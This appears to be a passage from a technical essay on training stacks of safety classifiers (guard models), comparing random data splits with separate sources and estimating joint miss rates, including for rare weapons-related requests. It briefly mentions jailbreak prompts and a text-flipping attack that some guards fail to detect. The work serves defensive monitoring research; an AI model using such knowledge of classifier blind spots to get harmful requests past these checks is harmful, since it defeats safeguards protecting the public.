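A guard model, unlike most of the image classifiers in those experiments, starts from a pretrained backbone, so it may need far fewer labelled examples and may lose much less accuracy when its data is halved. A learning curve, which plots a classifier's error against its number of training examples, shows how much accuracy it loses.

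### The power-law curve

For many kinds of model, error falls roughly as a power of the number of training examples, n:

error = floor + a·n^(−b)

The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data from the same source. The exponent b determines how fast the rest of the error shrinks, and a determines its size. Replacing n with n/2 multiplies the part above the floor by 2^b, so

error with half the data = floor + 2^b × (error with all the data − floor)

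Suppose a classifier has a floor of 4%, a miss rate of 10% at 20,000 examples and an exponent of 0.3. Halving the data multiplies the 6 points above the floor by 2^0.3, or about 1.23, so the miss rate at 10,000 examples is 4% + 7.4%, or about 11.4%. If two such layers had a φ of 0.60 when trained on the full data, splitting the data would break even if it lowered φ to about 0.51.

The table gives the miss rate at 10,000 examples for other floors and exponents, always starting from 10% at 20,000.

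| Floor | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.7% | 12.3% | 14.1% |
| 4% | 10.4% | 11.4% | 12.5% |
| 8% | 10.1% | 10.5% | 10.8% |

A developer can estimate b by training on three dataset sizes, each double the last. The drop in error from the first doubling, divided by the drop from the second, equals 2^b. In the worked case, the miss rates at 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 examples are 13.1%, 11.4% and 10%, so the drops are about 1.7 and 1.4 points. Measuring such small drops takes more than 1,000 harmful test prompts, because 1,000 prompts leave a margin of error of about 1.9 points on a miss rate of 10%.

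Levine and Feizi's classifiers with shared image features show how an error floor flattens the curve of error against data. Each halving of the labels per classifier multiplied the average error by about 1.10 between 1,000 and 200 labels, and by about 1.33 between 200 and 50. A curve with a floor of about 10% and an exponent close to 1 fits the errors at all three label counts.

### Results for guard models

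In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) of NVIDIA trained guard models from the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on different amounts of data. These reasoning guards write an explanation before giving a verdict. The researchers used a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, to write the explanations for training, giving it each example with its correct label. Most of the examples came from WildGuardMix.

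They scored each guard by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that the guard flags, or 1 minus the miss rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows F1 averaged over nine test sets, five of prompts and four of responses. For each size below the full dataset, Sreedhar and colleagues trained four guards on different random subsets.

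| Training examples | Prompts | Responses | All nine test sets | Standard deviation across subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.726 | 0.773 | 0.746 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 0.779 | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0.003 |
| 2,500 | 0.840 | 0.812 | 0.828 | 0.004 |
| 5,000 | 0.844 | 0.827 | 0.840 | 0.005 |
| Full dataset | 0.846 | 0.836 | 0.841 | – |

In the main comparison, a guard trained on 5,000 examples scored 0.842, practically the same as the full-data guard. With a second dataset, AEGIS 2.0, the full-data guard scored 0.846 and the 5,000-example guard scored 0.841.

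The low scores at the top of the table are partly due to too little training. Every guard went through its examples five times, so a guard with 500 examples received a tenth as many updates as one with 5,000. When Sreedhar and colleagues went through 500 examples 50 times, F1 rose to 0.828. That run had as many updates as the standard run with 5,000 examples, so using a tenth of the examples lowered F1 by only about 0.014. Developers who halve the data may therefore want to double the passes before attributing a lower score to the split.

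The backbone also supplies most of the score. Without any fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.774, so the full dataset added only 0.067.

A trained guard also learns little from many of the examples in a random sample. When Sreedhar and colleagues had a trained guard classify each WildGuardMix example four times, it was right all four times on 85% of them. Further training with extra copies of the difficult examples raised F1 from 0.841 to 0.848, a gain that training on the rest of the dataset after the first 5,000 examples had not produced.

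In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) also improved their guard by adding hard examples. They first trained it on about 127,500 examples, including 86,759 from WildGuardMix, and then on examples that it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. To find more of these, they trained three extra models on different subsets of the data. The final guard did better with the hard examples from all the models than with only those it had found itself. The added examples were chosen for their difficulty, so this improvement doesn't show that a larger random sample would have helped.

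In a third result, *PSRT* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found no significant improvement when the training data increased from 2,500 examples to 40,000. PSRT replaces a reasoning guard's written explanation with a fixed sequence of trained vectors, so that the guard can answer at once. The test trained only those 250 vectors. The guards themselves were GuardReasoner models, which had already learned from the dataset that supplied the 40,000 examples. The test therefore measures how much data the vectors need, and it is not strong evidence that the curve is flat for a whole guard model.

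In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained safety classifiers for images and text on fractions of a much larger dataset, of 1.5 million examples. Average F1 rose with every increase in data for all three backbone sizes, but the gain was smaller from half the dataset to all of it. Half of this dataset is still about 750,000 examples, so that smaller gain is weak evidence of how much accuracy a developer would lose by going from 20,000 examples to 10,000.

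### Reasoning guards and plain classifiers

The curve may be flat from 5,000 examples upwards because the reasoning guard trains on explanations. A plain classifier learns only from each example's label, while a reasoning guard also learns from about 300 tokens of text explaining why the label is right. Training on this text also transfers some of DeepSeek-R1's knowledge of harmful content.

Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that reasoning guards need less data than plain ones. Their evidence is that a plain guard with the same backbone scored 0.832 after training on all of WildGuardMix, which is lower than the reasoning guard scored after training on 5,000 examples. However, they didn't train a plain guard on 5,000 examples, so plain guards could lose just as little from having less data, even if they score slightly lower overall.

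Guards trained on one-sentence explanations, about 15 tokens each, scored 0.841, the same as guards trained on long ones. Another guard was trained with explanations for half the examples and only labels for the other half, so it could answer with or without an explanation. It scored 0.847 without one, compared with 0.832 for the guard trained on labels alone. Training on explanations seems to have taught the backbone something that helped even when the guard gave only a verdict.

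The SafeAtlas-VL guards were trained without written explanations, and their F1 was still rising at 750,000 examples. This fits the idea that such classifiers need more data. But these guards also had a wider task, judging images, requests and responses on a five-level scale, so their F1 might have been slow to level off even with explanations.

The difference matters because production stacks have good reason to use plain classifiers. In the NVIDIA tests, full-length reasoning made a guard take about 171% longer per item. Even where reasoning guards are fast enough, guards trained on separate examples still share an influence if one teacher model wrote all the explanations.

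### What average F1 hides

Classifiers with the same F1 score can have very different miss rates. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, a classifier that misses 50 harmful prompts and flags 285 harmless ones has an F1 of 0.85. So does one that misses 260 harmful prompts and flags one harmless prompt. A developer who halves the training data and sees the same F1 might therefore have a classifier with several times as many misses and fewer false alarms.

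Small differences in F1 can also lead to larger differences in missed prompts at a strict threshold. Suppose scores follow normal curves of equal spread, as in the earlier estimates, and a classifier with an F1 of 0.85 misses 15% of harmful prompts and flags 15% of harmless ones. If the developer raises the threshold until the classifier flags only 1% of harmless prompts, it misses about 60% of harmful ones. At the same 1% rate, a classifier that starts with an F1 of 0.84 and equal error rates of 16% misses about 63%, so a difference of 0.01 in F1 becomes a difference of about three percentage points in missed prompts.

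A developer of a stack needs to know how recall at a 1% false-alarm rate changes with the amount of training data, but none of these size comparisons reports it. Wang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each benchmark to maximise F1, and the thresholds ranged from 20 to 65 on a 100-point scale. NVIDIA's reasoning guards gave a verdict instead of a score, so they had no threshold to adjust. To measure the change, a developer would have to train classifiers on several amounts of data, set each one's threshold to give a 1% false-alarm rate on the same harmless traffic, and count the misses.

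An average over test sets can also hide a large loss on one of them. Cutting the AEGIS 2.0 guard's training data to 5,000 examples lowered its F1 on the AEGIS 2.0 response test from 0.844 to 0.740. The full-data WildGuardMix guard scored higher on that test, 0.770, without any AEGIS training. On the other eight tests, the AEGIS guard averaged 0.853 with 5,000 examples and 0.846 with the full data, so its overall average barely changed. The larger sample may have taught the guard how AEGIS annotators label responses, which would help only on their test. For a developer whose policy agrees with those annotators, though, accuracy on that test matters most.

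Every test set had equal weight in this average. One of them, SimpleSafetyTests, has only 100 prompts, and every guard in the comparison scored at least 0.990 on it, so it could show almost no loss.

Performance on unfamiliar attacks can change a lot while average F1 stays almost the same. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanations of the largest GuardReasoner model with trained vectors, its average F1 on five mixed test sets fell from 0.851 to 0.844, but its detection of FlipAttack, which disguises a request by flipping its text, rose from 1% to 96%. The same change to a smaller GuardReasoner model lowered average F1 by a similar amount, but FlipAttack detection fell from 30% to below 1%. These changes didn't come from a smaller dataset, but they show that a guard may not catch the same attacks after retraining, even if its average F1 is stable.

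Accuracy also varies by kind of harm. The largest SafeAtlas-VL guard named the correct category for 88% of test items about risky financial practices but only 53% of those about false beliefs. These aren't detection rates, since naming a category is harder than detecting harm, but a single learning curve is still unlikely to describe both categories well.

Wrong labels in a test set make a learning curve look flatter than it is. Suppose 10% of the prompts labelled harmful are really harmless and the classifier correctly lets them through. If halving the data raises the true miss rate from 5% to 6%, the measured rate rises from 14.5% to 15.4%. True misses have grown by 20%, but measured misses have grown by only 6%. Since the break-even condition depends mainly on the factor by which misses grow, the developer would greatly underestimate how much accuracy is lost by splitting the data.

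This problem is probably not small. Lenin and colleagues judged about a fifth of their classifier's apparent errors to be labelling mistakes. In SafeAtlas-VL, existing guard models labelled the requests and responses. On 600 sampled items, these labels exactly matched the most common human judgement only 52.5% of the time, though 83.8% were within one level on the five-level scale. The trained guard's predictions matched the human judgement more often, 59.8% of the time. Further improvement in the guard might therefore not raise its score on a test with labels of this kind.

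### Why a flat curve also suggests a small gain

If the curve really is flat, the accuracy loss in the fourth premise nearly disappears. WildGuardMix could supply 17 layers with 5,000 examples each and hardly lower their average F1. But the curve may be flat because guards trained on different random samples make nearly the same decisions. If so, layers trained on separate halves would also miss nearly the same cases, and splitting the data would make their errors little more independent.

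Splitting the data can raise each layer's squared error by the same amount that it lowers the covariance between the layers. This happens in the case described earlier, where halving the data doubles the variance due to the training sample and leaves the bias unchanged, so the split makes no difference to an averaged pair. In that case, a split that raises each layer's squared error by only 0.001 also removes only 0.001 of covariance.

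The floor also limits how far a split can reduce the misses that two layers share. If every classifier of this type makes the same decisions once it has enough data, the floor consists of particular prompts that all of them miss. With a floor of 8% and a miss rate of 10%, the prompts missed by both layers trained on a shared pool make up between 8% and 10% of harmful prompts. No random split can bring this below 8%, so splitting gains at most two percentage points. With a floor of 4%, splitting could gain up to six points, but the curve is steeper and each layer loses more accuracy.

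This reasoning requires the classifiers to agree on individual prompts, and a flat average doesn't show that they do. The four NVIDIA guards trained on different sets of 5,000 examples had nearly the same F1, but they would have scored about the same even if each had missed a different tenth of the harmful prompts. Sreedhar and colleagues don't report how often the four missed the same prompts. Liu and colleagues trained their extra models on different subsets because they expected those models to have different strengths.

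A developer can check this before committing to a data split by running the direct test described earlier, which compares two guards trained on the same examples with two trained on different ones. The test takes little compute, since each of the NVIDIA training runs took one to four hours on eight GPUs.

The inference also fails for categories with few examples. Suppose only 40 of 20,000 training prompts concern one kind of harm, which makes up 1% of the harmful test prompts. If halving the data raises the miss rate for that kind from 20% to 40%, the overall miss rate rises by only 0.2 points, so the overall curve looks flat. The layers may also differ more in this category than they do on average, because each receives a random share of the 40 examples.

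A classifier that stops improving with more data of one kind can still gain from data of another kind. The binary SafeAtlas-VL guards, trained only on examples labelled clearly safe or clearly unsafe, had an average F1 of about 68%. The average was about 78% when training also included the disputed examples and the five-level labels. Some of that gain came from the finer labels, but the result suggests that leaving out a whole class of examples can hurt performance far more than leaving out a random half.

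NVIDIA's two guards show the same pattern. Going from 5,000 examples to the full dataset hardly changed either guard's average, but the choice of dataset affected which tests each guard did well on. The full-data guards averaged 0.841 and 0.846 overall. The one trained on WildGuardMix scored higher on that dataset's prompt test (0.882 against 0.834), and the one trained on AEGIS 2.0 scored higher on the AEGIS response test (0.844 against 0.770).

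## Data from different sources compared with random halves of one dataset

NVIDIA trained guards separately on WildGuardMix and AEGIS 2.0, and they had nearly the same average F1 but did well on different tests. Guards trained on two random halves of WildGuardMix would probably not have differed this way, because both halves would have the same gaps and labelling rules. Using datasets from different sources can remove some of this shared bias, but it can also give each layer its own gaps or train the layers on conflicting definitions of harm.

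### How well classifiers work on another source's data

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on a language model's activations to detect malicious prompts, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The probes had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where the training and test prompts come from the same datasets, much like random halves of one pool. This means that a random malicious prompt scored higher than a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. When Fomin left a whole dataset out of training and tested on it, the AUC averaged over all prompts fell to 0.912.

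The loss varied a lot between datasets. Among the six that came with their own test sets, leaving the dataset out of training lowered accuracy by between 1.2 and 25.4 points.

Fomin attributes much of the loss to shortcuts. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also identifies the label. Such features are easy to find, since a classifier could identify a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. For example, if all the emails in a probe's training data were harmless, the probe may learn to classify any text formatted like an email as harmless.

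Shortcuts like this are one way separate sources could make the layers' misses less alike. A malicious email might get past a layer trained on harmless emails but not past a layer whose data contained no emails. However, a developer can't train a layer on malicious prompts alone. If the developer adds the same harmless prompts to both layers' data, the layers again share part of their training data.

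Two other studies allow misses to be separated from false alarms. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) tested probes trained on WildGuardMix on three other datasets. Ant Group's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) trained guard models to detect attacks on AI agents and tested them on its own benchmark and on prompts from five public ones. The table shows the simplest probe and the largest SingGuard model. SingGuard's false-alarm rates were calculated from its reported precision and the number of prompts of each kind.

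| Classifier | Test data | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix probe | HarmBench | 1.0% | No harmless prompts |
| WildGuardMix probe | ToxicChat | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| WildGuardMix probe | OpenAI-Moderation | 14.6% | 32.6% |
| SingGuard 9B | Its own benchmark | 1.4% | About 4% |
| SingGuard 9B | Five public benchmarks | 2.4% | About 33% |

SingGuard's miss rate rose by only one point on the outside data, while its false-alarm rate rose about eightfold.

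F1 can exaggerate such losses. The WildGuardMix probe scored 0.87 on WildGuardMix's own test and 0.46 on ToxicChat, but only about 7% of the ToxicChat prompts were toxic, so even a moderate false-alarm rate produced far more false alarms than correct detections. If half the prompts had been toxic, the same miss and false-alarm rates would have given an F1 of about 0.82.

A guard can perform poorly on another dataset even when the harm categories are the same. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tested a guard for AI companion chatbots on 1,391 dialogues from another dataset with the same 13 categories. Its F1 was only 0.42, and its accuracy was 73.5%, compared with 69.8% for a classifier that labels every dialogue safe. On a dataset with different categories, its F1 was 0.59. By contrast, the guard in *BabelSafe* (2026) was trained on a single dataset and performed well on six other benchmarks. The paper's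 explanation is that the dataset's written rules already cover many of the risks in those benchmarks.

All these tests measure one classifier at a time. They show that classifiers learn different things from different sources, but they don't measure how often two classifiers trained on different sources miss the same prompt.

### The case for pooling the sources

If two sources cover different harms, a developer can also combine them and train every layer on both. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for finance, medicine and law in *ExpGuard*. One of their examples is a request to hide large "haircuts" in asset valuations, which are reductions in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk. The request may be an attempt at fraud, but a guard without financial training data may classify it as safe.

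Choi and colleagues trained one guard on 19,907 examples from the three fields and 36,746 general ones. On a test set labelled by experts in those fields, it outperformed WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on responses. The test set came from the same project as the training data, which probably favoured their guard. Still, the result suggests that new sources can fill gaps that more general data would leave, and that a single classifier can learn from both.

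The general examples included samples from AEGIS 2.0, so a developer who trained one layer on this dataset and another on AEGIS 2.0 might train both on some of the same examples. Different datasets can also share a source of error if the same language model labelled them.

Pooling datasets is difficult because they label similar content differently. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Shieldstral* by turning every example into a yes/no question about a piece of content, such as whether it promotes violence. They also gave the classifier an instruction on how strict to be, with wording that depends on the dataset. Two datasets can then have different answers for the same text without contradicting each other, because the classifier is given a different question or a different standard.

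This let Calvi and colleagues combine about 54.1 million samples. Their 3-billion-parameter classifier had an average F1 of 0.849 on text benchmarks, the same as the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard. This is good evidence that one classifier can learn from conflicting sources. However, they didn't test a stack of two pooled layers or a stack of two source-specific ones, so the result isn't evidence that the pooled stack would do better.

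One of their comparisons shows that the OR rule can work badly for models trained on different data. They trained one version on public datasets only and another on those datasets plus examples a language model generated for fine-grained categories. They made a third by interpolating between the parameters of these two and a general-purpose model. The results below are from a test of fine-grained categories, with false-alarm rates again calculated from the reported figures.

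| Version | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public data | 54% | About 8% |
| Public and generated data | 5% | About 50% |
| Interpolated model | 14% | About 12% |

Stacking the first two versions at these thresholds would miss at most 5% of the violations, but it would wrongly flag at least half of the other items. The interpolated model avoids most of those false alarms but misses more violations. False alarms are unusually hard to avoid on this test because the items a classifier should not flag are often harmful in a closely related way, such as a description of kidnapping paired with a question about physical violence.

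The SingGuard team compared training on each of two data sources alone with training on both. For the first source, 74 language models wrote examples from descriptions of each risk. For the second, the models wrote more examples after seeing samples from the first. Each source supplied roughly half of the 935,405 training examples for user requests.

| Model size | First source only | Second source only | Both sources |
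|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, own benchmark | 94.55 | 93.20 | 94.88 |
| 9B, own benchmark | 96.70 | 96.58 | 96.95 |
| 0.8B, public benchmarks | 87.71 | 87.64 | 88.55 |
| 9B, public benchmarks | 90.23 | 91.37 | 91.29 |

The figures are F1 in percent. Using both sources always gave the best result on the team's own request benchmark, but by two points at most. On the public benchmarks, the 9B model did slightly better with the second source alone.

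The two sources have a lot in common. The same models wrote the examples from the same risk descriptions, one model annotated both sources, another checked the labels, and the second source grew out of the first. These small differences in accuracy are therefore better evidence about the effect of halving a large synthetic dataset than about the effect of collecting data in two independent ways. Layers trained on these two sources might still miss much the same prompts.

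### Why models trained on clusters can beat a pooled model

Better evidence for training on separate data comes from outside AI safety. *Cross-Cluster Weighted Forests* (Ramchandran, Mukherjee and Parmigiani, 2021) divided training data into clusters of similar examples and trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on each cluster. It then compared a weighted sum of the forests' predictions with the predictions of one forest trained on all the data. The table shows how the typical prediction error changed in one set of simulations.

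| Clusters | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.9% higher | 9.9% lower |
| 10 | 43.6% higher | 19.7% lower |
| 80 | 89.5% higher | 32.3% lower |

Training forests on separate clusters helped only with learned weights. A forest trained on one cluster may predict badly for examples from another, and with equal weights its bad predictions make the average less accurate. To avoid this, Ramchandran and colleagues fitted the weights by regression on the whole training set, which gives more influence to forests that predict well across clusters. In tests on data from 513 brain cancer patients, weights based on cluster size did almost as well as learned ones, but equal weights were not competitive.

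This does not show that each data supplier should have its own model. In the simulations, dividing the data by its true source gave inconsistent results compared with pooling. Random partitions with learned weights also beat the pooled forest when there were enough partitions. Ramchandran and colleagues suggest that clustering worked best because it gave each forest a narrow range of inputs to learn, whereas data from different sources often covered the same wide range. A safety team copying the method would group similar prompts regardless of source. It is uncertain whether this would help a fine-tuned language model, because the experiments used only decision trees and tables of biological data.

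Regression can give very little weight to a forest that predicts badly outside its cluster. A stack that uses the OR rule has no weights, so a layer that predicts badly outside its training data can still block any prompt by itself. Raising that layer's threshold reduces its influence, but also makes it miss more of the harmful prompts it was trained to catch.

In one special case, the OR rule could replace the weights. Ramchandran and colleagues also analysed a simplified model in which the clusters don't overlap and each forest outputs zero for anything outside its own cluster. The sum of the outputs is then the prediction of the one forest trained on the relevant cluster. With enough data, the error falls to 1/√2, or about 71%, of the pooled forest's error. A stack would behave similarly if every layer passed all prompts of kinds it wasn't trained on, because the stack would then block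 a prompt exactly when the layer trained on that kind did. But no other layer could catch a harmful prompt which that layer missed.

### Two source-specific layers and two pooled layers

Real layers are likely to fall between these extremes, catching some unfamiliar harms and missing others. In an invented example, a developer has 10,000 labelled examples about fraud from one source and 10,000 about weapons from another. A layer trained on one source misses 8% of harmful prompts on its own subject and 60% on the other, while a layer trained on the pooled data misses 10% on each. The source-specific layers' misses are independent within each subject, while the pooled layers' misses are correlated, with a φ of 0.60.

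| Harmful prompts | Number | Missed by fraud layer | Missed by weapons layer | Missed by both | Missed by each pooled layer | Missed by both pooled layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 500 | 40 | 300 | 24 | 50 | 32 |
| Weapons | 500 | 300 | 40 | 24 | 50 | 32 |
| All | 1,000 | 340 | 340 | 48 | 100 | 64 |

Each source-specific layer misses more than three times as many prompts as a pooled layer, yet fewer prompts get past the source-specific pair. The prompts that are hard for one source-specific layer are mostly easy for the other, so the two layers' misses have a φ of about −0.30 over the whole set, whereas a random split can't produce a negative φ.

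The advantage depends on how well each layer handles the other's subject. If a source-specific layer missed 90% of the unfamiliar harmful prompts instead of 60%, 72 prompts would get past both layers, more than with pooling. If misses are independent, the two approaches let through the same number of prompts when that miss rate is 80%. The advantage also shrinks if pooling doesn't reduce accuracy. If each pooled layer missed only 8%, about 51 prompts would get past both.

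The comparison so far ignores false alarms. If every layer blocks 1% of harmless prompts, the pooled stack blocks 1.4% of them when its two layers' false alarms have a φ of 0.60, and the source-specific stack blocks 2.0% when its layers' false alarms are independent. If we use the same normal-curve assumption and raise the source-specific layers' blocking thresholds until their stack also blocks 1.4% of harmless prompts, about 66 harmful prompts get past both layers, which eliminates the gain from separate sources.

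Training each layer on a different source is clearly worse than pooling if the layers block too much unfamiliar harmless content, as the WildGuardMix probe did on the OpenAI data. Suppose half the harmless prompts are about fraud and half about weapons, and each source-specific layer blocks 1% of those on its own subject and 3% of those on the other. Together, the two layers block about 4% of harmless prompts. Lowering this to 1.4% raises the number of harmful prompts that get past both layers to about 119, nearly twice as many as with pooling.

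A developer could reduce this problem by training both layers on harmless prompts from both sources and separating only the harmful ones. Each layer would then learn what ordinary questions about the other subject look like. But because it would never see a harmful example on that subject, it might also learn to treat everything about it as harmless, and then it would catch fewer of the other layer's misses.

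### Disagreement about what counts as harm

The worked example assumes that both sources use the same definition of harm. If they don't, two layers can disagree even about a prompt that is easy to classify under either definition. The WildGuardMix probes often disagreed with ToxicChat's labels in this way. *Beyond Linear Probes* lists prompts that ToxicChat labels harmless but the more complex probes flagged, including a request for bikini wallpapers and one for a love story in which the girl dies. The paper attributes the probes' low precision mainly to these differences in labelling rules.

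Under the OR rule, a stack blocks anything that any of its layers blocks. If one dataset's rules forbid profanity but allow violent fiction, and another's do the reverse, the stack will tend to block both, a policy that neither team intended.

Disagreement between the layers is useful when the prompt is harmful under the policy the developer wants to enforce. The developer can estimate how much disagreement is useful by labeling a sample of the disputed prompts under that policy. If the layers disagree on 200 prompts and 160 of them turn out to be permitted, the second source's data contributed to 40 extra catches and 160 false alarms, no matter how low it made φ.

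Scores for individual rules can help explain why two classifiers disagree. The classifiers in *PAM* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues, 2025) give a separate score for each of 17 written rules. If two such classifiers disagree mostly about one rule, their training data probably defined that rule differently. Disagreements spread across many rules are more likely to involve hard prompts.

People who share a written policy still disagree about some labels. When people rated responses against the policies in PAM's four test sets, their agreement averaged 0.630, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some policies covered matters of judgement, such as cultural sensitivity, so agreement may be higher for clearer rules.

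A developer who wants the layers to train on different content but the same definitions can collect prompts from two sources and relabel both sets under one policy. Instructions like those used for Shieldstral might make the relabeling unnecessary. Each layer would train on its own source with an instruction that states that source's standard, and in use both layers would receive the standard the developer wants to enforce. Calvi and colleagues showed that a single classifier trained on pooled data can follow a new policy this way, but a layer trained on only one source's standard might not learn to adjust to another.

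## Rare catastrophic harms when examples are divided between layers

In the fraud-and-weapons example, each layer had 10,000 examples of its own subject, but developers rarely have that many for the worst harms. A pool of 20,000 prompts might contain only three or six real requests for help with one step in making a biological or chemical weapon, and a random split could leave one layer with none of them. The resulting loss in detection would barely change the stack's overall joint miss rate.

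### Why real examples are scarce

Few people ask a chatbot for help with mass-casualty weapons, so ordinary traffic supplies few examples. The examples are also dangerous to hold, because a classifier that reads responses has to learn from harmful ones, and an accurate harmful response is a set of instructions. When Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its classifiers, Sharma and colleagues gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, chosen so that the answers would not be hazardous information.

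For some harms, the law makes training examples hard to obtain. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) point out that trying to generate child sexual abuse material is unlawful in several jurisdictions, including the United States, whatever the purpose. The material itself is not rare. A US clearinghouse received 67,000 reports of AI-generated abuse material in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023. The study concerns add-ons for image generators, but developers of other classifiers may face similar restrictions on what they can create or keep.

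Qualified labellers are also hard to find. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that the expertise to judge outputs about bioweapons may be scarce, and the shortage already affects less dangerous fields. For ExpGuard, the guard model for finance, medicine and law, Choi and colleagues had three language models label the test set. Several co-authors with banking experience checked the finance labels, but the team lacked the resources for expert checks in medicine and law. In finance, the experts and the models agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses, where 1 is perfect agreement). Models may do less well on questions that only a virologist could judge.

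Published category counts can hide how few examples a dataset has of a rare harm. ExpGuard's dataset sorts harmful content into 13 categories, including "Illegal Weapons" but none specifically for chemical or biological weapons. Even a large count for "Illegal Weapons" could therefore include very few examples about pathogens.

The same dataset shows that a small group of examples can matter a lot. Only 270 of its 58,928 examples, about 0.5%, are jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) collected from real use. ExpGuard was only slightly better than WildGuard at detecting jailbreaks about finance, medicine and law. After Choi and colleagues added 270 jailbreak prompts from those fields and retrained it, ExpGuard clearly beat every other guard they tested. Some of that gain may come from familiarity, because the tool that wrote the added prompts also produced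 one of the four sets of test attacks.

### How a random split divides a few examples

If each example goes to either layer with equal probability, the chance that all k examples of a subtype go to the same layer is

2 × (1/2)^k

If each example is randomly assigned to one of two layers with equal probability, the chance that one layer gets none is 25% with three examples. With six it falls to 3.1%, but the chance that one layer gets at most one is still 14/64, or about 22%.

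| Examples of the subtype | Chance that one layer gets none | Chance that one layer gets at most one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 100% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 2.1% |

A dangerous field has many subtypes, so at least one layer is likely to get no examples of some subtype. If there are ten subtypes with three examples each, and the examples are divided at random between two layers, the chance of this is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%. With four layers and three examples per subtype, every subtype is missing from at least one layer.

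### One informed layer compared with two

Suppose both layers train on all the examples of a subtype, each misses 10% of such prompts, and φ is 0.60. As before, their joint miss rate is 6.4%. Now suppose only one layer has seen the subtype. It still misses 10%, the other misses 60%, and φ is 0.20. The formula for unequal miss rates gives

0.10 × 0.60 + 0.20 × √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.40) ≈ 0.089

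So 8.9% of the prompts get past both layers, about 40% more than before. Miss rates this unequal limit φ to about 0.27, so a value of 0.20 is higher than it looks. The uninformed layer misses 89% of the prompts that get past the informed one.

The order reverses in three cases, if the other assumptions stay the same:

- The uninformed layer misses fewer than about 35% of the prompts.
- The uninformed layer still misses 60%, but φ is below about 0.03, so that its misses are almost independent of the informed layer's.
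- The two informed layers have a φ above about 0.88, which makes the second one nearly useless.

The outcome therefore depends on how well a layer handles a subtype missing from its training data. The table shows the F1 scores, in percent, that Choi and colleagues measured on prompts.

| Guard model | Average on six public benchmarks | Finance | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 68.4 | 2.4 | 38.5 | 11.8 |
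| Llama Guard 3 | 78.9 | 74.3 | 69.1 | 67.5 |
| WildGuard | 84.2 | 84.8 | 81.0 | 88.0 |
| ExpGuard | 85.7 | 94.1 | 91.2 | 94.6 |

ShieldGemma's public average poorly predicts its scores in the three fields. OpenAI's moderation service did even worse, with an F1 of 0.5% across the three fields combined, so it caught almost none of the harmful prompts. WildGuard did well without specialised training data. On responses, which the table omits, it scored 82.4% in finance but only 62.8% in medicine.

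These guards differ in much more than their data, so retraining ExpGuard without its specialised examples gives a fairer comparison. This lowered its F1 on prompts in the three fields from 93.3% to 85.3%, but its average on the public benchmarks fell only from 85.7% to 85.1%.

If half the test prompts were harmful and each guard's miss rate equalled its false-alarm rate, these F1 scores would mean that the guard with specialised data missed 6.7% of harmful prompts and the one without it missed 14.7%. Two informed layers with a φ of 0.60 would then jointly miss 4.2%, while an informed and an uninformed layer with a φ of 0.20 would jointly miss 2.8%. On these figures, the mixed pair misses fewer harmful prompts than the informed pair as long as its φ is below about 0.36.

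Fraud and bad medical advice are similar to the general harms in the rest of ExpGuard's training data, though. Requests about pathogens may be less similar, so a layer trained without examples of them could do much worse than 14.7%.

### Weighing rare misses against common ones

A split can lower the overall joint miss rate while making the stack worse at catching the most serious harm. Suppose one in every 1,000 harmful prompts belongs to the rare subtype. The split lowers the joint miss rate on all other prompts from 6.4% to 6.0% but raises it on the subtype from 6.4% to 8.9%. Among a million harmful prompts, the stack then lets through about 4,000 fewer ordinary ones and 25 more of the rare ones. The split is worthwhile only if a rare miss is less than about 160 times as bad as an ordinary one. Few developers would put the ratio that low if the rare prompts asked for help with a weapon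 that could kill thousands of people.

An attacker may also need several answers. Sharma and colleagues model a complex scientific process as a series of steps, and the attacker has to get help with each one. If there are five steps and the stack's misses are independent across steps, raising the joint miss rate from 6.4% to 8.9% makes it about five times as likely that all five requests get through. In practice, a disguise that works for one step will often work for the next. That makes complete success more likely at both miss rates, and the increase from one to the other less than fivefold.

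### What partitioned ensembles show about small groups

The arithmetic suggests that splitting data hurts small groups of examples most, but direct evidence is limited. Some appears to come from work on PATE, a privacy method in which many teacher models train on disjoint parts of the data and take a noisy vote. *A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles* (Tran, Dinh and colleagues, 2021) found that PATE can reduce accuracy more for some groups of people than for others. The tests used four datasets about income, bank customers, credit cards and Parkinson's disease.

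Their explanation rests mostly on the noise. If all k teachers agree, the noise reverses their vote with probability

1 − Φ(k / (√2·σ))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ at 50, the probability is about 39% for 20 teachers and 1.7% for 150. Where the teachers disagree, as they often do on borderline cases, the noise has more effect, and groups with many such cases lose more accuracy.

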